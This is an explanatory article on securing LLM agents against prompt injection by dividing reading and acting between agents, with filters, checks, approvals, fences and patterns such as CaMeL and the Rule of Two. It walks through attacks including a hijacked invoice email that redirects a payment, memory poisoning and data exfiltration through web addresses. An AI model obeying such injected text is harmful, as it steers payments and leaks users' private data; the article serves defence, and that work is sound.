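# Separating AI agents that gather information from agents that act, with filters and approvals between them

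## Why reading and acting are given to different agents

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task by repeatedly calling tools and using the results to choose its next step. Tools are functions outside the model, such as reading a file, searching a mailbox or making a bank payment. Many jobs require both reading and acting. An assistant that pays bills, for example, has to read them. But strangers write much of what an agent reads, and their text can change what the agent does next. Some designers therefore divide the work between two agents. One reads the strangers' text but has no tools that could do harm, while the other has those tools but never sees the raw text. Filters, automatic checks and human approvals control what passes between them.

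### How a model mistakes material for instructions

A language model by itself only produces text. Simon Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, described the usual way of connecting one to tools. The developer gives the model a notation for requesting a tool, such as an email search followed by the search terms. Ordinary code scans the model's output for that notation, runs the search and adds the results to the model's next prompt. The model's context is everything it receives at a given step: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the tool results so far.

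Willison's own version of this loop took a few dozen lines of code, but products have more parts. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a prompt builder that assembles the context, a parser that reads the model's reply, a dispatcher that runs tools and a permission gate. In agents such as OpenClaw, which people install on their own computers, each of these parts runs with the full privileges of the user who started the program.

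Prompt injection is text in the material an agent processes that makes it follow someone else's instructions. The weak point is the agent's context, which holds both the prompt and the data. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes the model F as computing F(p‖d), where p is the prompt, d is the data and ‖ joins the two strings end to end. Nothing stops d from containing instructions of its own.

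Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. The solution was to fix the structure of the command before inserting the user's input, so that the database never reads the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this doesn't work for language models. A parser can tell a command from a value because the database language has a grammar, but ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made much the same point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. It described detecting attacks, training models to prioritise instructions and highlighting the data as attempts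 to separate instructions from data in a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

Models receive labels that mark which text came from the user and which from a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes to measure which speaker a model internally attributes text to. They found that models make this attribution based on how the text sounds, so a command on a web page that reads like a user's request is internally represented as one, whatever its label. An attack based on this finding succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, up from baselines near zero. The degree of confusion predicted the attack's success before the model had produced any text.

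Whether this can be fixed inside the model is an open question. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible where instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing enforces a separation. Researchers are trying to remove that condition. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports on models that receive the system's instructions and the user's input through separate streams. Two of them, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, resisted injection better than single-stream versions trained on the same data, with no security training. That is encouraging, but the models are small, and a designer who has to ship a system this year cannot count on this approach.

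Attacks on AI agents often succeed. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 adversarial tasks on 15 combinations of agent platform and model, and the attacks succeeded in 20% to 70% of cases. The tasks include malicious add-ons and tampered memory as well as injected documents, so these rates don't measure prompt injection alone, and developers have since released newer models. Still, even the lowest rate, 20%, would be unacceptable in a tool that moves money.

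### One email, one wrong payment

A hypothetical small firm uses a single agent as its accounts assistant, with tools to read the accounts mailbox, look up supplier records and pay invoices. One Friday, a clerk asks it to pay the invoices that arrived that week.

1. The software around the model assembles a context from the firm's standing instructions, the list of tools and the clerk's request.
2. The model's first output is a call to the mailbox tool. The software runs it and adds the full text of three emails to the context.
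3. One email comes from a paper supplier whose mailbox an outsider has broken into. It holds an ordinary invoice for £4,200 and a sentence, addressed to any software handling the message, with an instruction to pay a different account from the one on file.
4. The model continues from a text that now contains two people's wishes about payment, the clerk's and the outsider's. Its next output is a payment call for £4,200 with the stranger's account number.
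5. The software finds a well-formed call to a tool that the assistant may use, and runs it.
6. The model reports to the clerk that it has paid three invoices.

The mailbox tool returned the mail and the payment tool made the payment, as their makers intended, and the clerk was entitled to ask. The outsider had no access to the firm's bank account, but needed only one sentence to steer the assistant, which did have access.

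### The same job, divided

The job can instead be split between two agents. The **reading agent** gets the three emails and no tools with consequences. For each invoice, it fills in a short form with the supplier, invoice number, amount and account number. This form is the **handoff**, the message the reading agent passes to the other agent. A **filter** is a step that removes, rewrites, labels or blocks material before an agent uses it. Here, one filter might strip invisible text from the emails, and another might reject any form whose amount field isn't a number.

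The **acting agent** holds the payment tool. It sees the clerk's request and the forms, never the emails. When it proposes a payment, an **action check** automatically allows it, refuses it or escalates it; a simple check compares the account number with the supplier's record. Escalation leads to an **approval**, in which the clerk sees the exact amount and account and gives or withholds permission. Ordinary software, the **orchestrator**, carries values between the agents and makes the tool calls. (In the research literature the reading agent often appears as the "quarantined" model and the acting agent as the "privileged" one.)

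In this version, the sentence in the outsider's email still reaches the reading agent and may well take it over; the system is designed on the assumption that it will. But the reading agent cannot pay anyone. The worst it can do with this invoice is put false entries in the form, such as the stranger's account number. When the acting agent proposes the payment, the check finds that the number does not match the record, so the clerk has to deal with a query on Friday afternoon before any of the £4,200 leaves the bank.

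The check caught the false number, but the division made the check's job manageable by limiting the outsider to four fields on a form. With an undivided assistant, the outsider could have used the same sentence to request any payment, or a search of the firm's correspondence. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) works through a similar case, in which an agent looks for this month's invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounting department. If a separate model inspects each file and may answer only yes or no, a malicious file can at worst be mistaken for an invoice, which its author could have achieved by sending a real one.

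### Where the idea comes from

Security engineers had the ideas behind this design long before language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. They also recommended locks that need two keys, because different people or programs can each hold one, and an attacker who deceives only one of them can't open the lock.

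*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a program with more privilege than its users. A timesharing company let its compiler write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned that file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to put debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, with no way to keep them apart. His remedy was to give the program an unforgeable token for each file that both names the file and permits writing to it, so that the user's authority stays separate from the program's own. The accounts assistant is also a confused deputy, and it is harder to fix because the words of everyone it acts for arrive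 in a single text. The NCSC suggests treating every attack of this kind as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

The division has a working precedent in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. The process handling each connection used to have full control of the machine, so a bug in the code that handled network traffic could give an attacker the same control. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split the program into an unprivileged process that handles network traffic and a small monitor process that performs privileged operations for it. The monitor checks each request against a list of what is permissible at that stage and shuts down if it gets an invalid one. It signs data with the server's private key on request but never hands over the key.

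After the split, about two thirds of the code ran without privilege. The change modified about 2% of the existing lines and added about three thousand new ones. Login time rose from 0.775 to 0.777 seconds. According to the paper's analysis, the split would have limited the damage from several earlier security holes and from some that were still unknown when it was built.

Agents will not get all of this as easily. OpenSSH's monitor is a conventional program that accepts a short list of request types, but in the accounts assistant, the requests go to another language model. If the handoff is allowed to contain free text, it can include the outsider's sentence, which can then mislead the acting agent too.

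Willison proposed this split for language models in April 2023. His design has a privileged model with the tools, a quarantined model that should be expected to go rogue at any moment, and a controller, which is ordinary software. Unfiltered output from the quarantined model must never reach the privileged one. When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and displays the summary, while the privileged model handles only the names under which the two are stored. Willison allowed an exception for output that software can verify, such as one category from a fixed list.

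He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants clumsier and harder to build, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model defeats its purpose. Later evidence supports that worry. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code. OpenClaw has no internal privilege boundary of this kind, but an orchestrator has to do much of the same parsing and dispatching, and its developers will make mistakes too.

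### Honest mistakes and a record of them

A firm would have reason to divide the work even if every supplier were honest, because models make mistakes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an assistant with unrestricted access to an operating system's commands might accidentally delete many files. If the accounts assistant loses a decimal point, £1,200.00 becomes £120,000. A single agent may pay the larger amount, whereas dividing the work gives a check or a person the chance to stop the payment. The first benefit Saltzer and Schroeder claimed for least privilege was that it limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also leaves fewer programs to examine after something goes wrong.

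Dividing the work also makes it easier to examine what happened afterwards. If one agent does everything, the log may show little more than that the assistant made a payment. With separate agents, the orchestrator can record what the reading agent reported, what the acting agent proposed, the result of the check and who approved the payment. The firm can then see whether the mistake was in reading the invoice or in approving the payment. The agents must not be able to alter this record, but Niu and colleagues report that OpenClaw-like agents lack access control and integrity protection for log files.

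### Why a general-purpose agent is harder to protect

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reduce the design to one principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions", meaning actions that harm the system or its surroundings. Untrusted input is anything that someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written or altered. At a minimum, the agent must be unable to call tools that could corrupt or disclose data. Either it never had those tools, or a fence (the withdrawal of tools at a set point) removed them before it began to read. The principle also covers the agent's output, since a summary can contain a link that leaks private data when the user clicks it.

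Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, defends a strict reading of "impossible", in which designers should assume that anyone who gets text into the context controls everything the model produces afterwards, including tool calls. This overstates the danger, since many attacks fail, but it seems right as a design assumption because an attacker whose email fails can send another.

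Giving reading and acting to different agents makes a system less general. People expect a general-purpose agent to take on any task, with powerful tools, while it reads whatever it comes across. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such an agent is unlikely to give reliable guarantees as long as the agent and its defences both rest on the current class of language models. Better models and attack detectors would help, but they remain heuristics, and an attacker needs to find only one case that they miss. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite computer vision, where after more than a decade researchers still have no full answer to adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier gets them wrong. Withholding tools does give a guarantee, but people can't choose which tools to withhold before they know the task. These judgements apply to today's models, and an architecture that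 really kept instructions apart from data could overturn them.

The accounts assistant can work under this restriction because paying invoices follows the same steps every week, and the emails only supply the figures. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the same of most work with email and calendars. But if a clerk tells the assistant to deal with whatever is in the inbox, the actions depend on what the emails contain. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's advice that systems that cannot tolerate the risk left after every precaution may not be a good use for a language model.

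## Deciding what each agent may read and do

To withhold the right tools, a designer needs to know what the job requires and who could interfere with it, which takes two lists. The first has each source the system reads and everyone who can write to that source. The second has each tool, what it changes and what it discloses. The designer then assigns each source and tool to the reading agent, the acting agent or neither.

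Ordinary software has to enforce each agent's permissions, because text in an email can override an instruction in the prompt that forbids payments. OpenAI advises companies that deploy agents to use authorisation controls that keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

### Who can write to each source

Who can write to a source matters more than who owns it. The accounts mailbox belongs to the firm, but anyone who knows the address can send text to it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls email a perfect source of untrusted content because an attacker can write to the model.

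Many calendars accept invitations from outsiders, who choose the title and description. This is easier to overlook because people think of a calendar as their own notes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), a mathematical study of agents that read untrusted text, gives such a calendar as an example of a source that a designer cannot treat as trusted.

Only accounts staff can edit the firm's supplier records, but an outsider may still be able to change them. If a clerk updates the bank details whenever a supplier emails new ones, someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can email false details for the clerk to enter. The records are trustworthy only if staff confirm each change another way, for instance by phoning a number they already hold.

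An agent's saved memory and tool descriptions are also easy to overlook, because people don't think of them as documents. In the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT, which Dongol models, a document or web page got the model to save an instruction in its long-term memory. Every later conversation loaded that memory, and the model's answers then leaked the user's messages. Agents often get tools from third parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. The software loads each tool's description into the model's context when a session starts, so the agent reads this third-party text before it reads any email.

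### What each tool changes or discloses

Tools that seem only to read can also send data out, and this risk is easier to overlook than the risk of a payment tool. Requesting a web page sends its address to whoever runs the site, so an agent that can compose addresses can put private data in them. The data has left the firm before the page loads. Willison points out that loading an image has the same effect. A web search also discloses its query to whoever runs the search engine.

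Giving the browser to a separate agent doesn't by itself prevent data theft. Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a demonstration by PromptArmor against Google's programming tool Antigravity. A malicious web page manipulated the Gemini model into collecting credentials and code from the user's workspace. A browser subagent then leaked them by visiting a malicious site.

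One precaution is to control which addresses the agent may open. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guide, describes a travel assistant that opens only addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself. This removes most of the danger, but not all. In one of Dongol's examples, an attacker runs two web pages, and an injection makes the agent read one page if a secret is 0 and the other if it isn't. Neither address contains private data, but the attacker learns whether the secret is 0 by seeing which page the agent requests. Each request reveals only one yes-or-no answer, so stealing a customer database this way would be slow, but one answer is enough to reveal some secrets.

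Refusals can also disclose information. If an attacker can see an error message that names a tool the agent was not allowed to use, the message may reveal a private setting.

### The lists for the accounts assistant

Suppose that, for convenience, the firm also wants the assistant to take payment dates from the shared calendar, open links to invoices that suppliers keep online, email suppliers with queries and save notes from week to week. The firm's list of sources might look like this.

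| Source | Who can write to it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request | The clerk | Acting agent |
| Accounts mailbox, with attachments | Anyone who has the address | Reading agent |
| Supplier records | Accounts staff, after phoning the supplier | Acting agent and the action check |
| Shared calendar | Staff, and anyone who sends an invitation | Neither |
| Web pages linked from emails | Whoever runs the site | Neither |
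| Notes saved in earlier weeks | Any agent that saved them, perhaps just after reading an email | Neither |

The tools need one more column, because a tool can be harmless in what it changes and dangerous in what it discloses.

| Tool | What it changes | What it discloses outside the firm | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the week's mail | Nothing | Nothing | The orchestrator, which passes the mail to the reading agent |
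| Look up a supplier | Nothing | Nothing | Acting agent |
| Pay an invoice | The firm's bank balance | The amount and a reference, to the payee | Acting agent |
| Email a supplier | Sends a message in the firm's name | Anything in the message | Neither |
| Open a web address | Usually nothing | The address and the visit, to whoever runs the site | Neither |

The firm has rejected every convenience it wanted, so the clerk will have to open linked invoices and send queries by hand. Some of the lost convenience is easy to recover. If staff keep the payment dates in a list that only they can edit, the acting agent can read that list instead of the calendar.

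The reading agent doesn't get the supplier records because, even without a tool to send them anywhere, it could leak them through its output. In Dongol's example, a plan gives a quarantined model the user's private notes and a stranger's email, asks it to draft a reply, and sends the draft to the stranger. An injection in the email can make the model quote the notes in the draft, which the plan then sends. Labels that follow private data through the system can catch this, but withholding the data from the reading agent is simpler.

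*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to data in the same way. In the proposed framework, a long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outsiders. Each task gets a new agent, which starts with no personal information, receives only what the task needs and is deleted when the task ends. A component called the data minimiser decides what to release and learns from how tasks turn out to adjust its policy. That may suit a personal assistant whose tasks can't be listed in advance, but a fixed table is easier to check for a firm that pays invoices the same way every week.

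The designer has to review the lists whenever the firm adds a tool. Dongol shows that an agent can be safe with access to either a mailbox or the web alone, yet leak data once it has both.

### Two rules about dangerous combinations

Willison's "lethal trifecta" names the combination that lets an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data out

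An agent that has all of these can follow an attacker's instructions to fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. One MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, provided the whole combination. It could read public issue reports, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and publish changes where outsiders would see them. Willison is most worried about people who mix tools from different makers, because no single maker can then protect them. He advises them to avoid the whole combination.

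The trifecta is easy to remember but covers only data theft. An outsider can redirect a £4,200 payment without learning anything private. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, acknowledges this gap and credits Meta's rule with filling it.

The Agents Rule of Two, which Meta published in October 2025, says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
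- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" covers actions such as payments and deletions. An agent that needs all of the properties in one session also needs supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta modeled the rule on a guideline in the documentation of Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025) explains in *Chromium Docs* that under the guideline, which dates from 2019, programmers should never combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

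Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The designer can prevent this by removing any one of the properties. The assistant could process mail only from trusted senders, or it could run in a test environment with no real data. Or it could read any mail and use real data, but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each choice makes the assistant less useful in a different way, and the rule is useful mainly because it requires the designer to choose one.

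Willison liked the rule but soon objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". An agent that combines untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to any system that matters counts as access to a sensitive system, even if the system isn't private. An agent without such access can still change things, but only somewhere like a sealed test environment. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

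Ayzenberg's interpretation answers the objection, but for tools that make payments, it reduces the Rule of Two to separating reading from acting. A payment tool is both a sensitive system and a way of changing state, so any agent that holds one already has two of the properties and may not read untrusted text. In the accounts assistant, the acting agent reads forms that another model filled in from the emails. The rule has no test for whether such a form is still an untrustworthy input, so it is safest to assume that it is.

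Meta doesn't present the rule as sufficient. The rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or against a user who confirms a warning without reading it. Some useful agents, such as those that run unsupervised in the background, are also hard to make comply with it.

Meta allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. For example, an agent might start with internet access but no access to sensitive systems, then lose the ability to communicate when it starts using internal systems. The guide leaves out most of the detail on how to do this safely, which matters because withdrawing a tool even slightly too late gives no protection.

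### What counts as a leak

Dongol works out when the withdrawal has to happen. In this analysis, each agent follows a plan, which a trusted planner fixes before the agent reads anything untrusted. A language model does the steps that need language, such as writing a summary. Trusted software called a monitor allows or refuses every tool call and read. One kind of successful injection gets the model to make a call that isn't in the plan.

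Under a strict definition of security, nothing an attacker receives may depend on the user's private data. Useful agents often fail this test. For example, a user may want an assistant to answer meeting requests with their free times, which tells strangers something private. Dongol therefore uses a weaker standard, relative security, which compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an injection can reveal nothing that the reference agent would not also reveal in response to some input.

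Suppose a stranger's email tells the meeting assistant to send the user's calendar. Under this definition that isn't a leak, because an ordinary meeting request would have obtained the same calendar. If the email also gets the assistant to send a password-reset code, that is a leak, because no email could make the reference agent send the code.

Dongol points out a loophole in the definition. Suppose a plan lets a stranger guess a secret and learn whether the guess is right. For any two possible secrets, some guess would tell them apart, so an injection that reveals the whole secret at once still counts as relatively secure. A stricter version of the definition rules this out, and Dongol's main result about fences still holds under it.

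### Where the fence has to go

In an example called the leaky summariser, a user named Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. Under the plan, the agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. The agent can also fetch web pages, though the plan never uses this ability. The email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's site, with the account number in the address. The model follows the instruction, which sends the number to the attacker. The reference agent never fetches anything, whatever the email contains, so the injection alone caused the leak, and Alice's agent is not relatively secure.

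The only difference with the fenced summariser is that the monitor withdraws the page-fetching tool when the summariser reads the email. The model can still try to fetch the attacker's page, but the monitor blocks the request, so the attacker receives nothing. Alice gets her summary as before.

Dongol then tries putting the fence in different places. In these examples, the agent can send messages, and the plan itself calls a lock that removes the sending tool for the rest of the run.

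- The late fence reads the email, then reads a secret, then locks. An injected call can send the secret in the gap before the lock.
- The middle fence reads the email, locks, and only then reads the secret. The secret is safe, but an injected call can send anything private that was already in the agent's memory.
- The early fence locks before it reads the email, which leaves no gap at all.

The one-way switch that Meta describes acts as a barrier partway through the agent's task. It works if the agent holds no private information while it is online, including any in the user's own request.

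### The fence theorem

The theorem extends the fenced summariser to any plan. Suppose the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives any of those tools back. Then the agent is relatively secure, no matter which text its model mistakes for an instruction. The proof relies on several conditions:

- Each instruction the model obeys produces a single tool call.
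- The moments at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance, so they don't depend on a secret or on the monitor's answers.
- The run ends. The result extends to runs that may never end, provided the model cannot go on obeying injected instructions for ever.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that get out, but not their timing, and never sees a refusal.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, and trusted software carries out the plan, so the model cannot skip or alter steps.

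The argument behind it is fairly simple. The attacker can't see any effect of a refused call, so the reference agent can wait during the refusal and the two agents will look the same from outside. Dongol produced the full proof with help from Claude Code, and the proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL verified it.

The condition about single calls matters because an injection that can run several steps and overwrite stored values may succeed without a forbidden tool. It can put a secret into a value that the plan was already going to send, and the plan's own permitted call then leaks the secret.

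Restoring an agent's tools is risky in any job that repeats. In another of Dongol's examples, an agent handles one email after another and regains its sending tool at the start of each round. The previous email is still in its context, so the model can follow instructions in that email. The remedy is to restore the tools only at the start of a new session with an empty context. Memory that persists between sessions defeats this protection, as the SpAIware attack showed, unless the monitor treats loading that memory as another untrusted read.

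A fence can also block work the user wanted. In Dongol's model of the GitHub case, the agent loses the tool that publishes changes as soon as it reads an issue report. This stops the theft of private data. But the user had asked the agent to look at the open issues, and resolving one may require publishing a change, which the fence would also block.

The undivided accounts assistant has the same difficulty, because it must read the invoices before it can pay them. A fence at the first email would remove its payment tool before it had paid anyone. Dividing the work avoids this because the agent with the payment tool never reads the emails. A person's approval can also let a plan use a tool after reading untrusted content, provided the person approves the exact call and not just the tool.

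The theorem covers only leaks. It does not cover an injection that makes an agent act without revealing anything, and a payment to the wrong account may be such a case. A fence around the payment tool would still refuse an injected payment, but relative security does not guarantee that the payments that do go out are correct. The theorem also does not cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, because without a plan fixed in advance there is no reference agent to compare them with. The single accounts assistant works this way, as do many general-purpose agents.

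Relative security also doesn't measure whether the agent does its job. The reference agent runs under the same monitor and so loses the same abilities, which means a monitor that blocks every call passes the test. An accounts assistant that never paid anyone would also pass, so the firm has to check separately that the assistant pays its suppliers.

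## Choosing how planning, reading and acting are arranged

Dongol's result about fences doesn't cover ReAct ("reason and act"), a common design in which the agent chooses each call as it goes. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) points out that choosing calls this way helps the agent cope with surprises but also gives an attacker a new chance to attack after each call.

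To close that opening, a designer has to decide who makes the plan, and when. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that differ in how much influence they allow untrusted text, and recommend combining them because no single pattern is likely to be enough for every use.

### Picking from a menu

In the **action-selector** pattern, the model translates a request into one or more actions from a list the developers wrote in advance. Ordinary software runs the actions and shows the user the results, which never go back to the model. A customer-service chatbot might have one action that fetches a link to the customer's last order and another that sends the customer to the page for changing a password.

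In this pattern the model never sees tool results, so they can't mislead it. The customer's message can still make the model pick the wrong action, but only one on the list. The pattern rules out every task in which the model has to look at something before it acts. The accounts assistant could use it to display last month's payments, but not to read an invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that using the pattern for an assistant that sorts a user's files would shift most of the work to the people who write the commands and lose most of the benefit of a model that can search by meaning.

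### Planning before reading

In **plan-then-execute**, the model turns the user's request into a fixed list of tool calls before it runs any of them. The results can supply values for later calls but can't add calls. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity.

Suppose the clerk asks the accounts assistant to "pay this month's invoices and tell my manager". The firm has to give the assistant one more tool, which emails the firm's own staff. The plan might be:

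1. Fetch this month's mail.
2. For each invoice, look up the supplier and make one payment.
3. Email the manager a summary.

The model then reads the mail, including the email from the paper supplier's hijacked mailbox. The outsider's sentence can't make the assistant email a stranger or delete the supplier's other messages, because the plan contains no such step. But the same model then fills in the payments, so the outsider can still change an account number or an amount. The outsider can also write part of the email to the manager, perhaps adding a request to approve an urgent transfer, which would come from the firm's own assistant.

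A fixed plan therefore protects the choice of actions but not the contents of a message or a payment, and in a payment the contents matter most. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find a company's latest report on the web and email a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can turn that summary into a phishing email, and the agent will send it while following its plan exactly.

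Some tools in a plan are also dangerous because they are so flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant whose plan contains only commands to find and move files. An attacker could use an injection to make those same commands find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

Del Rosario and colleagues suggest giving the agent only the tool that the current step needs, so that it has no email tool while adding up a total. They also describe an optional verifier, which may be a person, another model or a set of rules, that inspects the plan before anything runs. Both measures are sensible, but neither prevents a planned payment from going to a false account number.

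The pattern rules out tasks in which the choice of tool depends on an earlier result. For example, an agent that answers questions from a database cannot look at what one query returned and then decide to try another query. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend making a new plan when a step fails, which restores some flexibility. However, a planner that reads the failed step's output also reads whatever an attacker put there, so the new plan is no longer protected. It would be safer to tell the planner only which step failed.

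### Reading each document on its own

The **map-reduce** pattern is named after a method of splitting a large computation across many computers. In the "map" step, a separate model with no tools reads each document and returns a short answer in a fixed form. In the "reduce" step, ordinary code or an agent with tools combines the answers. The invoice search in which a model answers yes or no about each file works this way.

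When a separate model reads each document, a hostile document can falsify only the answer about itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this pattern to an assistant that recommends products from customers' reviews. One model per review ticks categories such as "good price" or "easy to use", and a further step adds up the ticks. A dishonest reviewer can manipulate the model into ticking every category, but a glowing review could achieve the same result. The reviewer can't make the assistant disparage a rival product. In the accounts assistant, reading each email separately would stop the outsider from altering other suppliers' invoices.

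The pattern rules out work that requires reading several documents in light of each other, such as following a dispute through a chain of emails. Someone also has to choose the categories in advance, and a shopper who knows little about toasters may not think of the right ones.

### Using values without reading them

Map-reduce is a special case of the **dual model** pattern, Willison's split between a privileged and a quarantined model. In the stricter version, the acting agent receives the reading agent's output only as an **opaque variable**, a named value that it can pass to a tool but can't read.

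For the clerk's request, the acting agent asks for the details of each invoice, and the orchestrator stores them under names such as `$AMOUNT1` and `$ACCOUNT1`. The acting agent calls the payment tool with those names, and the orchestrator substitutes the real values when it makes the call. Finally, the acting agent asks the reading agent for a summary, receives the name `$SUMMARY` and passes that name to the email tool.

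The outsider can't influence the choice of tools, but the values are no safer than before. `$ACCOUNT1` may hold the stranger's account number, and `$SUMMARY` may hold anything. Hiding the values also removes a possible check, because an acting agent that could read the amount might notice that £4,200 had become £420,000.

The pattern rules out tasks in which the acting agent has to reason about the material's content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a partial workaround for an assistant that compares job applicants. The privileged model writes a sentence with gaps, such as "candidate X is the best because of Y more years of experience", and a program fills them with values that quarantined models took from the CVs. But the privileged model has to write that sentence without information about what makes the best candidate stand out.

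### Writing the plan as a program

In **code-then-execute**, the planning model writes a complete program before any model reads untrusted material. The program can call tools, and it can call a reading model that has none. For the clerk's request, it might look like this:

```
paid = []
for email in fetch_mail(this_month):
    if reader("Is this an invoice?", email) == yes:
        invoice = reader("Extract supplier, number, amount", email)
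        record  = look_up_supplier(invoice.supplier)
        pay(record.account, invoice.amount, invoice.number)
        paid.append(invoice.amount)
send_email(manager, "Invoices paid:", count(paid), "Total:", sum(paid))
```

The loop can pay any number of invoices, even though the planner doesn't know how many there will be. The program also makes clear where each value comes from. The account number comes from the supplier's record, so the number in the outsider's email never reaches the payment tool. The email to the manager contains only a count and a total, so the outsider can't insert text into it.

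The amount still comes from the email, so a hijacked supplier can overcharge. The program's safety also depends on the model that wrote it. Another program might take the account number from the invoice, or have the reading model summarise the month's mail for the manager, and the outsider would again control the account number and the summary. The pattern only works for tasks whose steps the planner can anticipate, but branches and loops let it anticipate more than a plain list does.

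### Deleting the request after using it

The patterns so far offer little protection against a hostile user, or an honest one who pastes hostile text into a request. **Context minimisation** addresses this. The model translates the request into something narrower, such as a database query. The software runs the query and deletes the request from the model's context, so the model writes its reply from the results alone.

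Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes text meant to obtain a large discount. That text can still affect which offers the chatbot looks up, but not how it presents them, because the text has been removed by then. Willison found this pattern slightly confusing, but thought it should work if the results can't contain any of the original text.

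The pattern rules out replies that depend on the user's own words. In a medical chatbot that passes questions to a doctor, the strictest version deletes even the model's summary of the symptoms before the model explains the diagnosis, so the explanation can't refer to anything the patient said. The accounts assistant hardly needs the pattern as long as the clerk types the requests and doesn't paste in suppliers' emails.

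### CaMeL labels every value

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, develops code-then-execute into a full system. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees the trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A reading model without tools turns untrusted text into structured values. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

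CaMeL also attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and their labels.

Nikolaou and colleagues show why the labels are necessary with a three-step plan. The program reads a chat channel, has the reading model find Bob's email address in the messages, and sends Bob a note about a meeting. Anyone who can post in the channel can supply a different address, even though nothing is wrong with the plan itself. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would stop the note.

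In the accounts assistant, a policy could require the account number to come from the supplier records, whatever program the planner wrote. A stricter policy could make the assistant useless. One example rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids sending money when either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. Every invoice amount comes from an email, so under that rule the firm could not pay any invoice without an exception or a person's approval.

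The evidence on CaMeL's usefulness is mixed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with comparable task performance. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. It completed 49, its policies blocked 26, and the other 22 plans ran but didn't do what the user had asked. The researchers expect stronger models to write better plans, but that may not help with the 26 blocked tasks if they need values that the policies treat as untrusted.

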